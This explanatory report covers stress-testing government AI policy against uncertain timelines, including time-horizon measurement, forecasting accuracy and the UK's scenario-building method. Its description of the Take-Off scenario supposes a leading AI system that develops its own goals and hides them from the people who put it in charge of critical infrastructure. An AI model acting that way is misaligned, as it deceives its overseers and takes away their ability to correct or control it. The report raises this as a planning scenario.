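# How governments can test their plans against faster-than-expected AI progress

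## What does it mean to stress-test an AI timeline?

Governments make plans about artificial intelligence that take years to carry out, such as retraining schemes, permits for data centres and defences against automated cyberattack. Each plan depends on an assumption about how fast AI will advance, even if nobody wrote it down. An AI timeline makes that assumption explicit by estimating when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Stress-testing a timeline means testing the policies that depend on it. An analyst moves the date earlier or later than most people expect and checks which policies would still work.

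Stress-testing a timeline is usually part of a technology assessment, a structured study, done for decision-makers, of how a technology may develop, what effects it may have and what the options are. Its findings matter only as far as they bear on a choice those decision-makers face. For AI, an assessment might cover which jobs and public services would change, what new dangers would appear, and what a ministry could do about both and at what cost. The pace of AI progress affects all of these. If a study describes the effects correctly but gets their timing wrong by three years, a ministry may adopt a suitable policy too early or too late.

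### Forecast, scenario, stress test, contingency plan

People often use these four terms as if they were interchangeable. All four can apply, for example, to the moment when an AI system can do a month-long software project unaided, meaning a project that would take a skilled programmer about 167 working hours.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability attached. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) extended a six-year trend to estimate that AI will be able to complete a month-long project sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The paper called this extrapolation naive, since it holds only if the trend continues. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) repeats the exercise for a workday, a week, a month and a year of human work, and labels the results an extrapolation. Its error bands come from resampling the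 AI models on the chart 10,000 times, so they leave out uncertainty about the test tasks and the chance that the trend bends, which a forecaster has to estimate.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans. It doesn't have to be the most likely one. A scenario might be that in spring 2027 two American companies start selling a system that finishes month-long projects, software firms stop hiring, and by autumn criminals have a free model nearly as good. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five scenarios for the year 2030 without giving a likelihood for any of them. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows after 2028, to "Take-Off", in which the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Take-Off is a fast scenario, one in which AI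 abilities grow faster than the recent trend.

A stress test checks whether a policy would still meet its aim under harder conditions than expected. Suppose a ministry plans to open a retraining scheme for programmers in 2029, assuming that jobs will disappear gradually. In the spring 2027 scenario, the scheme would open about two years after hiring stopped. That finding about the scheme holds whether or not the scenario comes true.

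A contingency plan sets out what the government will do if a particular event happens, including who acts, what triggers the action, which legal power they use and who pays. GO-Science offers its scenarios for use in stress tests and contingency plans, and one scenario can serve both. But a stress test produces a list of weaknesses, so someone still has to write the contingency plan.

### Deep uncertainty, and two ways of planning

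AI progress is a case of deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or even on which outcomes are possible. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point to expert timelines that differ by orders of magnitude and to abilities that can appear abruptly. Without an agreed probability for each date, a ministry cannot set its spending as an insurer would, by multiplying likelihood by damage.

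GO-Science seems to go too far when it says that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Nobody in 2026 can measure what a 2029 system will do, but another year of measurements will make some of the scenarios now being considered much less plausible, and a government that follows those measurements can use them in its planning.

Mengesha and colleagues contrast two styles of planning. Under "predict, then act", officials rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Pandemic influenza headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials were right to expect a pandemic, but their plan failed because it did not allow for people who spread COVID-19 without symptoms. A plan for AI could easily fail because it assumes the wrong date. The British method can also miss this sort of danger entirely, because the National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging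 risks more than two years away.

Under "monitor and adapt", a government picks steps that hold up across many futures, tracks a few measurements, and decides in advance what it will do if they reach certain values. Dutch flood planners and American defence planners work this way. Some AI developers have adopted a version of it called "if-then commitments", in which they commit to taking a specified safety measure if tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability. This doesn't require anyone to predict when a model will gain that ability.

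This approach still requires some prediction. Whoever places the tripwire must judge how much time will remain once something crosses it. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the parties may also disagree about whether anything has crossed it. Predicting and then acting is sensible for a hazard with a long, steady record, which AI lacks.

### How the time horizon works

The best-known measure for monitoring AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

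METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. In the original study, picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds, writing a program that converts data files from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting slow financial software to run about thirty times faster takes eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the human times from successful attempts. For very long tasks it mostly relies on estimates. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

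AI agents, meaning models with software that lets them use tools and run commands, then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task. The analysts plot success against task length and fit a curve, for which Kwa and colleagues give the formula:

*p* = σ( β × (ln *h* − ln *t*) )

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixth if β is 0.77. Kwa and colleagues found about the same range, with 80% horizons four to six times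 shorter than 50% horizons.

The 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes the simplest model of this, in which an agent runs the same risk of failure in each further minute of human-equivalent work. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, hence the half-life in the title, and the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% one.

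The observed gap is wider than that, partly because tasks of equal length are not equally hard for a model. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the model to succeed 80% of the time, the tasks must be short enough to exclude most of those it always fails. Errors in the human completion times probably widen the gap too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the best models' 50% horizons should perhaps be about 30% lower and their 80% horizons about 20% higher. Together, these corrections would reduce a fivefold gap to a threefold one, though both are very uncertain.

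The measure is not the time a system can run unattended, and AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It mostly covers software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times it uses also come from newcomers to the work. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held for large projects, a month's work for a newcomer would take an insider one to four days.

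Judgement is even harder to capture. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The formula's predictions can be roughly checked against real work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the best models had a time horizon of about a work week. If we treat that as a 50% horizon of 40 hours and assume a slope typical of earlier models, the curve gives about a 90% chance of success on a three-hour task. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents inside OpenAI finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. So "can do a month-long project" is a more demanding standard in an office than on METR's tasks, and anyone writing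 an assessment has to say which standard they are using.

### Lead time against time left

The central problem fits in one line. A policy is in time only if

**lead time < time left before the policy is needed**

where lead time runs from the first sign of a need to a working policy or service that meets it, and the time left runs from that same first sign. Lead time includes noticing, deciding, finding the money, often passing a law, and then hiring and building.

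For the month-long project, the right-hand side can be worked out from the time horizon. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the time left is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go. From 40 hours to 167 takes about two. At 80% reliability the starting point is lower, around 8 hours if the fivefold gap still holds, and the climb takes more than four. Faisal gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, while Kwa and colleagues found about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Counting from November 2026:

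| The system finishes a month-long project | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| half the time | 7 months left | 14 months left |
| four times in five | 16 months left | 31 months left |

These extrapolations are for the kind of task METR measures, and office work may lag well behind, but they still show how much the inequality depends on lead time. A retraining scheme that takes two years to set up would be ready in time in only one of the four cells. If it took one year, it would be ready in three. A labour ministry can do little about the doubling time, but it can shorten the lead time by drafting the law and signing up training colleges beforehand.

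When growth is exponential, waiting for a clear signal leaves little time to respond. A tripwire at 80 hours comes only about one doubling before a 167-hour event, which at the recent rate is under four months. In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated whether governments could carry out particular emergency responses in time for various AI crises. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not do so without preparing beforehand. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 responses, with at most two ratings each, and they consider the results tentative.

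Suppose a ministry takes the median date from the best forecast and schedules its policy to be ready that day. Even with a perfectly calibrated forecaster and no construction delays, the policy will be late in half of the futures the forecaster considers possible, by the definition of a median.

Outcomes in the early half are not unusual, either. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance to anything above about 40. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March a new model had a horizon of roughly 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". November's horizon of one work week matches her 40-hour mark, with six weeks of the year left. The comparison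 is rough because METR had changed its tasks in between, but a ministry that had prepared for her median would have faced a system well beyond it.

A late plan also falls further behind as AI keeps improving. In the fastest case in the table, the two-year retraining scheme opens almost 17 months after AI can do the month-long project. If the doubling continued over those months, the systems on sale when the scheme opened would be handling projects that take a person about two years, and the scheme would be training people for the wrong jobs.

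Preparing for faster progress than actually occurs also does harm. If the world turns out like Slow Burn, a government that rushed will have paid for retraining places nobody needed, or held back useful products with rules written for a danger that had not arrived, and people will be less likely to believe its next warning. A ministry that is ready early can limit some of this harm by postponing the scheme's opening, whereas a late one cannot make up the lost months. A statute or a finished data centre is much harder to put on hold. The ministry therefore needs to test the retraining scheme against Slow Burn as well, to find out which parts it could pause and which it would be stuck with.

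## How well have forecasts of AI progress held up?

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. Expert panels have repeatedly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests, while carmakers, robotics researchers and some of the best-known forecasters of rapid progress have named dates that they later missed or moved back. A ministry that wants to test a retraining scheme against several dates will take most of them from published forecasts, and it can't correct those forecasts simply by making every date earlier.

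### The large surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers about future AI milestones since 2016. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave even odds that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2060. When Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey a year later, that date moved to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, reports both shifts.

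The two questions are similar, since machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Yet the 2023 answers are 69 years apart, which is five times the shift in the forecast after a year of AI news. Some respondents may have allowed time for employers to adopt the machines, but the review also attributes the gap to how the questions were framed.

Nobody can yet say whether a forecast for 2060 was wrong, even if the median has since moved, but some of the surveys' shorter-range answers can be checked. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, scored the 2016 survey's near-term milestones and gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. This score averages the squared gap between each probability and what happened. Perfect foresight scores 0 and answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the researchers did slightly better than chance. Language and programming advanced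 faster than they expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. The 2022 respondents did worse. They expected it to take years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT, which could write one, was released a few months after they answered.

Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts have moved towards earlier dates under every method they review. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasts based on the growth of computing power also moved earlier. They treat this agreement among independent methods as a stronger signal than any one method. They seem to give it too much weight, because the forecasters all saw the same AI models come out and read much of the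 same commentary.

Forecasts agree on direction but still differ on dates. The Metaculus median and the survey median of 2047 are 14 years apart, and Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some of the difference arises because the forecasts are of different things. A question on a forecasting website must be possible to settle, so it usually describes a narrower and easier version of AGI.

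The review identifies several weaknesses in the forecasting methods. Nobody has a track record on AGI, because no AGI forecast has come due. The leading tests of AI ability often stop being informative within two years, as the best models approach full marks. No one has systematically replicated the most influential computing-power models. Earlier research, based on limited data, also suggested that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The review itself defines high-level machine intelligence inconsistently, in one place as outperforming people at every task and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical person. Language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers then checked.

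### Forecasts that can be scored

Forecasting tournaments give better evidence because they ask about events a few years away. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, gathered 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Four of them concerned AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts had given the actual results on these four an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

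The same general advance in language models raised all of the scores, so it is fairer to count the superforecasters' errors on the four outcomes as one bad miss than as four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have multiplied to about three in 100,000.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they were not cautious about technology in general. They expected machines to be removing between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. For planners, the most useful result is probably that neither the individual forecasts nor the much better combined forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The questions favoured this rule somewhat, because many of them concerned things that change slowly.

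The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of experts, and AI has quickly reached or come close to levels the panel expected much later. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* records that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, which is too small a sample to support any firm conclusion. The time horizon forecast is a clearer example. In April and May 2026, experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) acknowledges that METR measured one of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

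The most famous miss was in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the expert panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Each of these seven problems carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day. Just before the announcement, Metaculus users expected a proof in about 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent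 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that many of those users had not updated their entries, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better, at least over a single year. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict that year's progress. Of the 421 who answered, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the results. The last column here gives the actual rise as a percentage of the forecast rise, so 100% is a perfect forecast and a higher figure means progress was faster than forecast.

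| | When asked | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
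| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

Some of the starting figures were already out of date. For instance, a new OpenAI model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, and the revenue figure used an old number for OpenAI. Epoch AI calculated that the revenue forecast would still have been far too low with a better starting figure.

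Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 predicted AI test scores a year ahead about as accurately as those who expected it sooner. Someone can predict next year's scores accurately and still think the tests have little to do with replacing workers. A government therefore can't use a good one-year record to decide whose long-range date to believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, accuracy on the early questions also had no relation to people's views of long-term risk.

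The second half of 2026 also brought a dispute over whether AI can now do the forecasting. In February, superforecasters gave a median date of 2028 for AI to outperform them on ForecastBench, the institute's own test, and experts said 2030. These figures come from *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services. By July the institute was reporting that AI had matched superforecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on some questions, and that none of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August reliably beat that price. An AI system could do well on those questions mostly by copying the price. In a separate Metaculus contest that ran from January to April, professional forecasters still narrowly beat the bots.

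### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Driverless cars are the standard example of a technology that arrived later than forecast. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, predicted that they would provide most of the company's rides within five years, but Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but Tesla didn't open its first, small robotaxi service until 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares the technology to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because the cars' abilities improve faster than operators can expand to new cities and meet each new set of regulations.

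The abilities of general-purpose robots have themselves developed more slowly than forecast. The median researcher in the 2016 survey expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then.

The *AI 2027* team's revisions are harder to classify. Their scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland's own median was later. In April 2025 he expected AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2031. He moved that to 2033 in July and to 2035 in November, largely because the team had corrected and then rebuilt its forecasting model. News outlets reported the delay, and Lifland,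 Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the coverage contained substantial errors.

Within three months, the AI Futures Project had reversed direction. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in the time horizon, among other things. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought Automated Coder would need from three years to one, based on his judgement of one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had impressed him. Given his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months,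 a third of his total revision.

The latest revision, from summer 2026, moved the dates slightly earlier again. The AI Futures Project now estimates that events are moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so the scenario has been too fast so far, but not by much. At 75% of that pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group is assessing its own forecasts, though it does list misses, such as a Chinese national AI drive that hasn't happened and a rise in public concern that doesn't appear in its chosen poll. Its forecasts also now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that it was allowing for government intervention and other delays, so the old and new dates aren't quite comparable.

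Ajeya Cotra's January forecast soon looked too low, and she may have overcorrected in February. Her January median for the year's longest 50% horizon was 24 hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she added a few more in case growth had sped up. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a February post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, raised her guess to more than 100 hours. November's work-week horizon was above her January median but less than half of her February guess. That guess could still be closer to the truth than the published numbers suggest because, as she had warned, METR might struggle to create tasks long enough to measure the best systems.

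### Should planners simply add speed?

Governments have good reason to test their plans against faster AI progress. AI systems have mostly scored higher on tests than expert panels predicted, sometimes reaching a given score years earlier than forecast. A ministry that plans around a panel's median forecast for this kind of ability should expect to be late.

At any given moment, the forecasts already known to be wrong will tend to be the ones that were too slow. An event that happens early immediately proves every later forecast wrong, but a forecast of 2035 can't be proved too early until 2035 has passed. The Riemann proof has already shown that people who expected it in the 2040s were wrong, while forecasts that are much too optimistic about household robots in the 2030s won't be proved wrong for years. People are also more likely to remember the forecasts that were too slow. The proof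 led to headlines such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), and a forecast that comes within a point of the result, like the one for FrontierMath, doesn't get that sort of attention.

Some of the misses also depend on how the forecasting questions define success. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026, its 17 forecasters had a median prediction of December 2035. Alpöge's proof doesn't settle that question, because he guided Claude through much of the work and released 17 million lines of computer-checkable code instead of a conventional paper. Similarly, some experts on the institute's panel gave low odds for 2027 because the prize rules impose a two-year wait after publication, which is unrelated to AI's mathematical ability.

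Headline figures can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched its expert panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute reworded this after critics pointed out that panellists had been predicting how the panel would vote, not estimating the probability of rapid progress.

The tasks that forecasters got wrong include Olympiad problems, programming puzzles and formal proofs, which all have answers that a computer or a marking scheme can check. Developers can train models against that kind of feedback. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, whose tidy problems with quick feedback differ a good deal from real AI research, where people work in parallel on enormous bodies of code. Driverless cars suggest that progress can be much slower when the work is done in public and under regulation. Yet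 the forecast for revenue, which is a real-world measure, was too low by almost half, so assuming that progress is fast on tests and slow elsewhere doesn't work as a general correction either.

A fixed correction assumes that forecasters will keep making the same mistake. But people learn from being wrong, and anyone who knows that their next revision will be towards an earlier date should make it now. Lifland moved his forecast four years later, then moved it earlier. For abilities that a computer can check, starting from the recent trend is better than subtracting years from an expert median, since the experts in the 2022 tournament couldn't beat the trend. This also fails when the trend changes, as Cotra's January forecast shows.

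The table suggests how wide a planner's range should be. A range covering all five test results would have had to run from about 0.75 to 1.75 times the expected gain, even though the forecasts looked only one year ahead and came from people who followed the field closely. Including revenue and public concern would have widened the range to between about a tenth and more than double. Forecasters disagree much more over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a median of 2050 for AGI, if it arrives this century, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. Kokotajlo expects Automated Coder before the end of this decade. The milestones differ, but neither group's record would justify a government in planning for one view and ignoring the other.

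Forecasts this unstable also need frequent review. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. The annual *International AI Safety Report* already needed two interim updates in the autumn of 2025. The AI Futures Project aims to revise its dates every quarter, and in one quarter Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half. A ministry that adopted Cotra's 24-hour median in January 2026 and reviewed it once a year would still be using it in December, ten months after she abandoned it.

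## How does a government build a set of AI scenarios?

Forecasts of AI progress disagree widely, so a ministry can test its plans against several futures instead of one. The test will only reveal weaknesses that show up in the futures chosen for it. GO-Science chose sets of futures in 2023 and 2026, and has described its method well enough for an outsider to follow most of the steps.

### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

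GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes four stages in building a set of scenarios. The team rushed the first set to have it ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government took part in workshops and reviews.

The team began by listing 27 open questions about AI, such as whether systems would learn to improve themselves and how the public would feel about them. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome but whose course is unknown. The five were how capable AI systems are, who owns and can access them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how far countries cooperate.

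For each uncertainty, the team then wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI would improve gradually and only respond to people's requests. At the high end, an early form of AGI would set its own goals and act in the physical world. GO-Science acknowledged that a choice between two extremes was unrealistic, but using only two outcomes for each of the five uncertainties kept the number of combinations to a manageable 32.

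In the third stage, the team compared every outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to find five that were diverse and interesting enough. Finally, the team wrote the five up as stories and moved some outcomes back from the extremes. A scenario called "AI 'Wild West'", for example, ended up with 3 out of 5 for capability.

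### How to rule out combinations

The third stage uses morphological analysis, which Ritchey (2022) describes in *General Morphological Analysis* as a way of modelling a problem without measuring anything. Analysts break the problem into a few variables, list the values each can take, and work out which combinations could exist. They test pairs of values rather than whole combinations, and if two values can't go together, they discard every combination that contains both.

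A miniature version with three two-way uncertainties has eight combinations:

| | Capability | Adoption | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | modest | narrow | small |
| B | modest | narrow | large |
| C | modest | wide | small |
| D | modest | wide | large |
| E | advanced | narrow | small |
| F | advanced | narrow | large |
| G | advanced | wide | small |
| H | advanced | wide | large |

Suppose the analysts decide that AI can't put large numbers of people out of work if few firms use it. They can then drop B and F, which combine narrow adoption with large job losses, leaving six combinations. When every uncertainty has two values, ruling out one pair of values removes a quarter of the original combinations, so it would remove 8 of GO-Science's 32.

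Later exclusions often remove fewer combinations, because they overlap with earlier ones. If the analysts also decide that firms will always buy AI that works well, they rule out advanced capability with narrow adoption. This removes only E, because F is already gone. If they then rule out modest capability with large job losses, that removes D, and four combinations remain.

That last step may be a mistake. Perhaps the analysts think modest AI would eliminate few jobs only because few firms would buy it. In that case capability affects jobs through adoption, and they have no separate reason to rule out D, in which firms buy modest AI anyway and lay people off. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, warns that beginners often constrain a model twice in this way and so exclude possible futures. GO-Science avoided this mistake in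 2026 by including a scenario quite like D.

The pairwise test saves no work on small problems. The miniature has 12 pairs of values to judge and only eight combinations, and the 2023 exercise had 40 pairs and 32 combinations. As uncertainties are added, however, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of pairs. *N* uncertainties with *v* values each give *v*^*N* combinations and ½*N*(*N* − 1)*v*² pairs. The 2026 framework has six uncertainties on a five-point scale, which give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

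Analysts can rule out a pair for three kinds of reason. It may be a contradiction in terms, as when Swedish planners considered building bomb shelters only in the largest cities while giving everyone in the country the same quality of shelter. It may conflict with what people know about the world, as with a plan to prevent earthquakes. Or it may be possible but undesirable, like giving rescue crews specialised equipment without the training to use it. In a set of AI scenarios, nearly all exclusions will be of the second kind, and knowledge of how AI behaves changes every few months. Ritchey tells analysts to write down the reason for each exclusion as they make it, because they will soon forget it and someone will ask.

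In most of the models Ritchey has seen, analysts keep only 1 to 10% of the combinations. GO-Science kept 13 of 32, or 41%. One possible reason is that its model was unusually small. Another is that, as Ritchey finds, analysts can seldom rule out much about the distant future.

### The 2026 scenarios

For the second set of scenarios, GO-Science worked with the UK's technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. They rewrote the evidence and all the stories. GO-Science says it used the same method as before, although the only elimination and vote it describes are from 2023.

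The most useful change was to separate AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it, which brought the number of critical uncertainties to six. In 2023 a single uncertainty had covered both, so a country where everyone works with AI could get the same score as one where AI has replaced all workers.

GO-Science gives each scenario a capability score of 1, 3 or 5, depending on whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the forefront and that the public can afford the best systems. A high score for security means that AI systems do what their operators intend and that misuse is limited. A high score for displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

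| | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These are the scores in the scenarios themselves. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution, which seems to be a slip.

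In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all computer code by 2030 but still struggles with open-ended work, because developers have run short of computing power and specialised data. Firms adopt it about as slowly as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century. Most of the jobs lost are junior. A fall in AI share prices in 2028 slows growth for a while but doesn't cause a recession.

In Open Frontier, AI has the same abilities, but progress slows because international conflict has disrupted the chip supply. Models that anyone can download have almost caught up with the best private ones, and they spread about as fast as the early internet did. Firms in the most exposed sectors lay off junior staff and some managers. Criminals and hostile states use the same cheap models for cyberattacks that defenders struggle to stop.

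In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does by 2030, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable and wages rise. Earlier accidents and attacks have led allied countries to agree on safety standards, though they can't easily check who is complying.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, employers use the same AI to replace people. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Two American companies supply most of the AI and take much of the profit. Because people without wages spend less, the UK gets very little of the growth expected from such powerful technology.

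In Take-Off, AI systems work on improving AI, which helps them overtake human experts. The US and China are racing each other and have neglected safety. The leading system has developed its own goals and hides them from the people who put it in charge of critical infrastructure. The British economy grows as fast as it did after the Second World War, and unemployment is above recession levels.

The two slow scenarios describe AI's abilities in almost the same words, and so do the two middle ones. These pairs make the set more useful than five unrelated stories because they help an official work out why a plan fails. If a retraining scheme works in Augmented Growth but fails in Transformation Economy, AI's abilities can't be the cause, so the official has to look at employers, markets or foreign governments. No other scenario describes AI's abilities the way Take-Off does, so if the scheme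 fails there, the official can't tell whether the cause was the speed of progress, the arms race, the restrictions on access or the disobedient AI.

### What the design choices cost

GO-Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so the thirteen government bodies in its workshops could accept a common set without agreeing on the odds. But anyone who uses the scenarios to make a decision will assume some odds, perhaps without noticing. Two of the five scenarios are slow, two are middling and one is fast, so a reader might put the chance of a take-off at about 20%, although the team chose the five for variety. The health department assumed advanced AI would arrive and used only the three faster scenarios.

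GO-Science also left out any response by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy to a scenario and see what changes. It admitted in its first report that a government which does nothing until 2030 is implausible. The omission probably makes the scenarios bleaker than they would be in reality. Transformation Economy, for example, has mass unemployment with no new taxes, benefits or training to soften it.

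The rule is also hard to keep. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the countries that agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs. AI also transforms public services, including healthcare. Neither could easily happen unless the British government acted. An official deciding whether the UK should join such an agreement would find the benefits already in the scenario, and might conclude that joining adds nothing.

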